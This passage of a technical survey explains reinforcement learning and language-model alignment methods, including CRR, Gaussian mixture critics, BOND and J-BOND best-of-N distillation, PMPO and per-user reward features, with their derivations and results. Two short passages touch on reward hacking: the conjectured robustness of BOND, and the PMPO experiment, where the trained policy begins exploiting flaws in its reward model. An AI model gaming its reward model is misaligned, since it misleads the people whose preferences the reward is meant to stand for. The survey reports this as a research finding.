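Across the 16 tasks with tabulated scores, the best of CRR's three versions matched or beat every rival method on all but the rodent maze. However, choosing the best version after seeing the results gives CRR an advantage. The exponential version alone beat every rival on eight tasks, and the binary version did so on eleven, sometimes by less than the reported uncertainty. CRR outperformed its rivals most clearly in controlling the human figure, which has many joints, and the exponential version did best there.

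Wang and colleagues suggest that the binary filters discard too much data on hard tasks. On the running task, the binary version used only 10–12% of the recorded actions, and the binary max version used 2–5%. On easy tasks, strict filtering helped, perhaps because a few good examples were enough.

At test time, the program also samples several actions from the trained policy and uses the critic to favor the better ones. All the CRR scores include this step, which generally raised them, so CRR's lead over behavior cloning is not due to the filter alone.

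CRR can also get worse during long training. If the critic overestimates the recorded actions relative to the policy's own, more bad actions pass the filter as the policy improves. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) later tested CRR with two critics, using the lower of their estimates. Removing the second critic from this improved version cut performance by 20.8%, and removing layer normalization, which keeps a network's internal signals at a steady scale, cut it by 16.5%.

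### Predicting a distribution of returns

A distributional critic predicts how likely each possible return is, rather than only the average return, and agents with such critics had often done better on hard control tasks. The usual design, C51, spreads its probability over 51 fixed values between a minimum and a maximum that the user chooses. If the range is 0 to 100, the values are 2 apart and the critic can't represent a return of 150. Having to choose the range is inconvenient. In the revised Acme paper, D4PG, which uses this kind of critic, was the only algorithm whose settings Hoffman and colleagues had to change between two sets of control tasks.

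*Revisiting Gaussian mixture critics in off-policy reinforcement learning* (Shahriari, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) replaced the fixed values with a weighted sum of five normal distributions. The network learns each distribution's weight, center and width, so the critic can shift to cover any range of returns. Barth-Maron and colleagues had proposed this kind of critic and its training method in 2018, but found that it did worse than the fixed-value design. Shahriari and Abbas Abdolmaleki are marked as equal contributors to the 2022 paper.

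Training starts with a recorded step from state $s$, with action $a$, reward $r$ and next state $s'$. The program draws $M$ possible next actions from the policy. For each one, it draws $N$ possible returns $z'_{ij}$ from a slightly older copy of the critic, which keeps the targets stable. It then adjusts the current critic $Z_\theta$ to give higher probability to the returns that these samples imply, by minimizing

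$$\ell(\theta) = -\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log Z_\theta^{(s,a)}\big(r+\gamma z'_{ij}\big).$$

With a reward of 1, a discount of 0.9 and a sampled return of 20, the critic learns to give more probability to a return of 19. The same loss works for any distribution if a program can sample from it and differentiate its log-probability.

Shahriari and colleagues compared the new critic with C51 and an ordinary critic. All three used MPO to improve the policy and had the same settings and network architecture, except that the ordinary critic had an extra 51-unit layer to make the comparison fair. On 25 simulated control tasks, with ten runs each, the new critic performed about as well as C51 on most and clearly better on the hardest, which involved a human figure or an arm handling objects. A smaller test with DDPG, which improves the policy differently, showed the same pattern.

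To find out why predicting a distribution helped, they studied a critic with a single normal distribution. If it predicts a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the targets have mean $\bar\mu$ and standard deviation $\bar\sigma$, the loss is, apart from constants,

$$\frac{(\mu-\bar\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma^2.$$

An ordinary critic minimizes only $(\mu-\bar\mu)^2$. The new loss might help in two ways. It gives errors more weight where the critic predicts a narrow spread, so an error of 2 adds 4 to the loss if $\sigma = 1$ but only 0.25 if $\sigma = 4$. Learning to predict the spread may also give the network more useful internal features.

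Shahriari and colleagues tested these two effects on four hard tasks, with five runs each. The better features alone helped on three tasks. The reweighting alone could ruin learning, but the two together matched the full distributional critic. In their discussion, they credit the improvement to better features, but the experiment suggests that reweighting also matters when combined with those features.

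The new critic removes the need to choose a range, but it has its own settings. The number of normal distributions made little difference, although the human-figure tasks seemed to need more than one. The initial widths had to be very small on tasks with the arm. Shahriari and colleagues had no proof that training with this loss converges, and they left for future work a comparison with quantile critics, which also need no preset range. They released the code in Acme.

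The dblp bibliography lists two other reinforcement learning papers by Shahriari from these years. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), with Abdolmaleki as first author, is about training one policy for several goals at once. *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023), with Patrick Emedom-Nnamdi as first author, is about using a teacher to help an agent that collects data in rounds and updates its policy only between them.

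## Training language models from feedback

Many of the people who built Acme moved on to language models together. Twelve of BOND's 20 authors, including Shahriari, also co-wrote the 2022 revision of the Acme paper by Hoffman and colleagues. PMPO grew out of the control research. Five of its 12 authors (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg, Heess, Riedmiller and Shahriari) had already worked together on the 2021 paper about multiple goals and the 2022 paper about Gaussian mixture critics.

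The earlier methods apply to language models because a language model is a policy, and its whole response to a prompt can be treated as a single action. BOND and PMPO both appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. As of February 2026, dblp listed no 2026 paper by Shahriari, and ML Anthology lists none either.

### Best-of-N sampling

A simple way to get better answers from a language model is to draw N responses to the same prompt, score them with a reward model and keep the best. This method, called best-of-N sampling, requires no further training, but every answer takes about N times as much computation. BOND (Best-of-N Distillation) moves the extra computation to training, where the model is trained so that a single response is as good, on average, as the best of N.

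To do this, Sessa and colleagues first worked out how likely each response is to win. Let $p_{<}(y)$ be the probability that a random response from the reference policy has a lower reward than $y$, and $p_{\le}(y)$ the probability that its reward is lower or equal. If no two different responses have the same reward, the probability that Best-of-N sampling returns $y$ is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}(y) = p_{\le}(y)^{N} - p_{<}(y)^{N}.$$

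The first term is the chance that none of the N draws is better than $y$, and the second is the chance that all of them are worse than $y$. The difference is the chance that $y$ is the best response drawn.

If the model is equally likely to give an accurate or a vague summary, then with N = 4 a vague summary is selected only if all four draws are vague, which has a probability of 6.25%. The formula gives the same answer, $0.5^4 - 0^4 = 0.0625$.

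The formula is simpler for longer responses because each one is so unlikely. If a response has a higher reward than a fraction $p$ of the reference policy's responses, its probability is multiplied by about $Np^{N-1}$. For $N = 4$ this is $4p^3$, which is 0.5 for a median response, about 2.9 for $p = 0.9$ and 0.004 for $p = 0.1$.

This is also the best policy for an ordinary RLHF objective in which the reward is $\log p$ and the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy has weight $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. A larger N therefore has the same effect as a weaker penalty. Because of the logarithm, avoiding bad responses matters more than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 0.1 to the 0.2 quantile adds 0.69 to this reward, while moving from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12.

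The quantile depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so a response with an extremely high score counts no more than any other top-ranked one. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this, together with the emphasis on avoiding bad responses, makes the method more robust to reward hacking, but they did not test this directly. Using ranks would not help if the reward model ranked padded answers above concise ones, because Best-of-N sampling would then select the padded answers.

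### How BOND trains the model

BOND minimizes the divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the Best-of-N distribution. The two directions of the KL divergence lead to different kinds of training:

- For the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the program draws N responses from the reference policy, picks the best and trains the model to imitate it.
- For the backward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{BoN}})$, the model generates its own responses. Reinforcement learning then makes each one more or less likely, depending on its estimated quantile and on how far the policy has moved from the reference.

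The forward direction can spread the policy too widely, and the backward direction can make its responses too uniform. Sessa and colleagues therefore combined them in a Jeffreys divergence, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}} \,\|\, \pi) + w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}).$$

They tested the mixture on XSum, a task of writing very short summaries of news articles. The policy and the reward model were both versions of T5, an older Google language model. They estimated the quantiles for each prompt from 16 responses by the reference policy. With N = 8, an equal mixture reduced both divergences, which neither direction did alone. It also raised the reward quantiles about as much as the backward direction did, and more than the forward direction did. The results for N = 4 and N = 16 were similar.

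When N is large, drawing N responses for every prompt is too slow, and the power of $N-1$ magnifies any error in the estimated quantiles. BOND avoids both problems by working in small stages. Taking the best of two responses from a policy that already matches Best-of-2 is equivalent to taking the best of four from the original policy, so ten perfect rounds would give Best-of-1,024.

In practice, a second policy, the anchor, starts as a copy of the reference policy. The model learns to match the anchor's Best-of-2 distribution, the anchor is updated to match the model, and the process repeats. On XSum, with the anchor updated every 1,000 steps, the reward kept improving, whereas training with a fixed N of 4, 8 or 16 leveled off. Both methods got about the same reward at a given KL divergence from the reference policy.

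### J-BOND

The version meant for practical use is J-BOND, named after the Jeffreys divergence. Generating text is the slowest part of this kind of training, so J-BOND generates only three responses per prompt. One training step works like this:

1. Draw one response from the policy and two from the anchor, and score all three.
2. Make the better of the two anchor responses more likely.
3. Give the policy's response a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. Subtract the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the anchor. Make the response more or less likely according to the result.
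4. Apply an extra KL penalty, with weight $\gamma$, for moving away from the anchor.
5. Move the anchor's weights a small fraction $\eta$ of the way toward the policy's.

The number 16 makes the crude reward right on average for a median response. Such a response has a probability of 1/4 of scoring below both anchor responses, so its average reward is $-\tfrac14 \log 16 = \log 0.5$, which is exactly the log of its quantile. At other quantiles the match is only approximate:

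| Quantile of the response | Ideal reward, $\log p$ | Average J-BOND reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.72 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.03 |

J-BOND is therefore much too lenient only with the very worst responses.

Sessa and colleagues tested J-BOND on Gemma models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, using conversational prompts in batches of 128 and equal weights for the two divergences. On the larger model, they compared an anchor that moved 2% of the way to the current policy at each step with one that jumped to it every 50 steps. The reward rose equally fast with both, but the gradual anchor kept the policy much closer to the reference. On the smaller model, a faster anchor made the reward rise faster, and a larger $\gamma$ slowed the policy's drift and could improve the reward at a given KL divergence.

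The main comparison was between J-BOND and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a response more likely if its reward is above a baseline. The researchers ran REINFORCE on the 7B model with the standard RLHF objective and four values of $\beta$, from 0.001 to 1. REINFORCE was sensitive to $\beta$, and larger values gave lower rewards. J-BOND's reward and KL divergence both rose steadily during training, and it got a higher reward than any of the REINFORCE runs at the same KL divergence.

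This is good evidence that J-BOND optimizes a given reward model efficiently, but it does not show that people would prefer the answers. REINFORCE also used only two responses per prompt, while J-BOND used three. J-BOND removes the need to choose $\beta$ in advance, but someone still has to decide when to stop training because the policy keeps moving away from the reference.

### Related methods and the Gemma models

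Other researchers had the same idea at about the same time. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, by Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025), also trains a model to match the Best-of-N distribution, but uses only the backward divergence and has no moving anchor. In their tests on controlled text generation, it achieved trade-offs between reward and KL divergence that were among the best more often than other methods did. Sessa and colleagues also cite BonBon, by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, which imitates the best response and trains on pairs of the best and worst responses.

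*Faster WIND*, a later paper by Yang, Mei and colleagues (2025), calls iterative BOND "prohibitively expensive in practice". It connects the method to self-play, in which a model improves by competing against versions of itself, and uses this to design a more efficient alternative. The criticism probably applies less to J-BOND, which needs only three responses per prompt and which Google DeepMind had already used on models it released.

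Those models were Gemma 1.1 (2B and 7B), RecurrentGemma (2B and 9B), which has a different internal design, and CodeGemma 1.1, a programming model. According to Sessa and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Gemma 1.1 7B beat Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct, another open model, on both safety and following instructions. The two models differ in far more than their final training, so little of this advantage can be confidently credited to J-BOND.

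Shahriari's credits on the first Gemma report and the Gemma 2 report only partly match this list. Sessa and colleagues cite the first report for Gemma 1.1. The RecurrentGemma report credits six of BOND's authors, but not Shahriari.

### PMPO: learning from good and bad examples

BOND needs a reward model that can rank any response, but feedback often comes in a simpler form, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, cannot use such feedback directly because it needs a good and a bad response to the same prompt. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, designed PMPO to learn from any mixture of the two, including only one kind. It maximizes

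$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \mathcal{D}_a}[\log \pi(y)] \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \mathcal{D}_r}[\log \pi(y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_a$ holds the accepted examples and $\mathcal{D}_r$ the rejected ones. The first term makes good responses more likely, the second makes bad ones less likely, and the third keeps the policy near the reference. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between good and bad examples.

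With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only the first term remains, and the model imitates good examples. Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that this resembles the binary version of Critic Regularized Regression, which imitates the actions that its critic rates above average and ignores the rest. PMPO also learns from the examples that this filter would discard.

The KL term comes from the derivation itself. The ideal target is the reference policy restricted to good responses. It can be described by listing the good responses, or by starting from everything the reference policy produces and removing the bad ones. The second description needs the KL term, which trains the model to imitate the reference policy.

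Suppose the reference policy gives four responses with a probability of 0.25 each, and users reject two of them. If the objective only penalizes the rejected responses, it grows without limit as their probabilities approach zero, and it says nothing about where the freed probability should go. The policy could move it all to gibberish. Adding the KL term with $\beta = 2$ exactly cancels the terms for the rejected responses, leaving

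$$0.5\log \pi(y_1) + 0.5\log \pi(y_2),$$

which is highest when the two good responses have a probability of 0.5 each. In general, the derivation gives a weight of one divided by the share of bad responses. PMPO replaces this with a single fixed $\beta$ for all prompts, which is simpler but no longer exact when the share varies.

#### Results on control tasks

Abdolmaleki and colleagues first tested PMPO successfully on standard mathematical test functions, then tried it on simulated control tasks, such as making a human figure run. A critic rated four possible actions in each state, and the program labeled the top two good and the other two bad. PMPO matched or beat its predecessor, MPO. Even training on bad actions alone worked well, but only with $\beta$ above about 1. With good actions alone, $\beta$ made little difference.

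The clearest evidence for the value of bad examples comes from a simulated robot arm that learned to stack objects from recorded data. The dataset had 140,000 episodes, many of them poor. A critic labeled each action in the first 40,000 episodes as good or bad. Behavior cloning on all the episodes replaced the KL term because the exact probabilities under the reference policy were unavailable.

| Training signal | Average reward |
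|---|---|
| Behavior cloning only | 24 |
| Good actions and behavior cloning | 26 |
| Good actions only | 27 |
| Bad actions and behavior cloning | 77 |
| Good actions, bad actions and behavior cloning | 93 |

Imitating good actions hardly helped because there were too few of them, but telling the policy what to avoid tripled the reward. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make this effect strong, so the gain on ordinary data could be much smaller.

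#### Results on language models

For the language experiment, they trained Gemma 2B on 500,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model gave four responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them to select two good examples and two bad ones. Computing the KL divergence over all possible responses would be impossible, so they computed it exactly for the next token at each position of a sampled response and summed the results.

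Using both kinds of examples raised the reward faster than using either alone, and PMPO was competitive with DPO. GPT-4, acting as judge, also preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Gemma model, but this preference weakened partway through training because the policy had begun to exploit flaws in the reward model. The version trained on both kinds of examples began exploiting these flaws first. PMPO's faster learning therefore helps only if the reward model is reliable or training stops before the policy exploits its flaws.

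This experiment used labels from a reward model, so it did not test PMPO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, for which the method seems well suited. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also note that learning from bad examples requires a good estimate of the KL divergence, which is easy to get for a language model whose token probabilities are available but otherwise takes many samples.

### Reward features for individual users

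BOND and the language version of PMPO both relied on a single reward model for everyone. Barreto and colleagues instead gave each user a separate reward function built from shared parts. A neural network turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a list of $d$ numbers, the reward features $\phi(x,y)$. The reward for user $h$ is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{h,i}\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

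With two features, one for detail and one for humor, a detailed answer might have the values (2, 0) and a funny one (1, 2). For a user with weights of 1 and 0, the rewards are 2 and 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that this user will choose the detailed answer 73% of the time. For a user with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the rewards are 1 and 1.5, so the formula predicts that this user will choose the funny answer 62% of the time.

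The network learns both the features and the weights of the people who supplied the training data, so nobody has to name the features. It learns them from ordinary comparisons of two responses that also record which person made each choice. For a new user, the program keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights. This is standard logistic regression, which takes little computation and few examples.

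Barreto and colleagues also analyzed how to collect the data. With $m$ people each making $n$ comparisons, the main part of their bound on the gap between training error and true error is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)},$$

where $V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much the model's error varies from one comparison to another for the same person, and $V_{\text{between}}$ how much the average error varies from person to person. More comparisons per person reduce only the first part. If the two variances are equal, 1,000 people making one comparison each give a bound about 2.3 times as tight as 100 people making ten each.

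#### Tests with simulated users

The main experiments used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 training examples, and a version of Gemma 1.1 2B that output reward features. Each artificial user either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as length or number of adverbs, which made 8,192 possible users. The model learned its own features without being given these properties.

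After ten comparisons from a new user, a model with 32 features predicted that user's choices about 70% of the time. Fitting new weights to an ordinary reward model's features did no better than not adapting, so the gain came from distinguishing between users during training. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance. Both models are now old, and the test relied on preferences such as how many adverbs an answer contains, which few real people have, so this result is weak evidence of how well current models can learn a person's tastes from examples.

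Barreto and colleagues then used the personal rewards for Best-of-N sampling, with up to 40 responses per prompt from two Gemma 2 models. The response chosen with the personal reward won more often than the one chosen with the ordinary reward, and its lead grew with N. They did not train a language model on the personal rewards, but they suggested existing methods that could produce a policy for any set of weights.

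A more realistic test replaced the artificial users with 8 or 10 existing reward models, each trained on real people's preferences. Each model in turn was held out as the new user, and the program adapted to it with 50 comparisons. Reward features matched or clearly beat the ordinary reward model in most cases. The test included only examples on which at least three of the models disagreed with the majority, so it measured performance where disagreement was unusually high. Each reward model also averages over many people. Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real individuals, but they did not test any.
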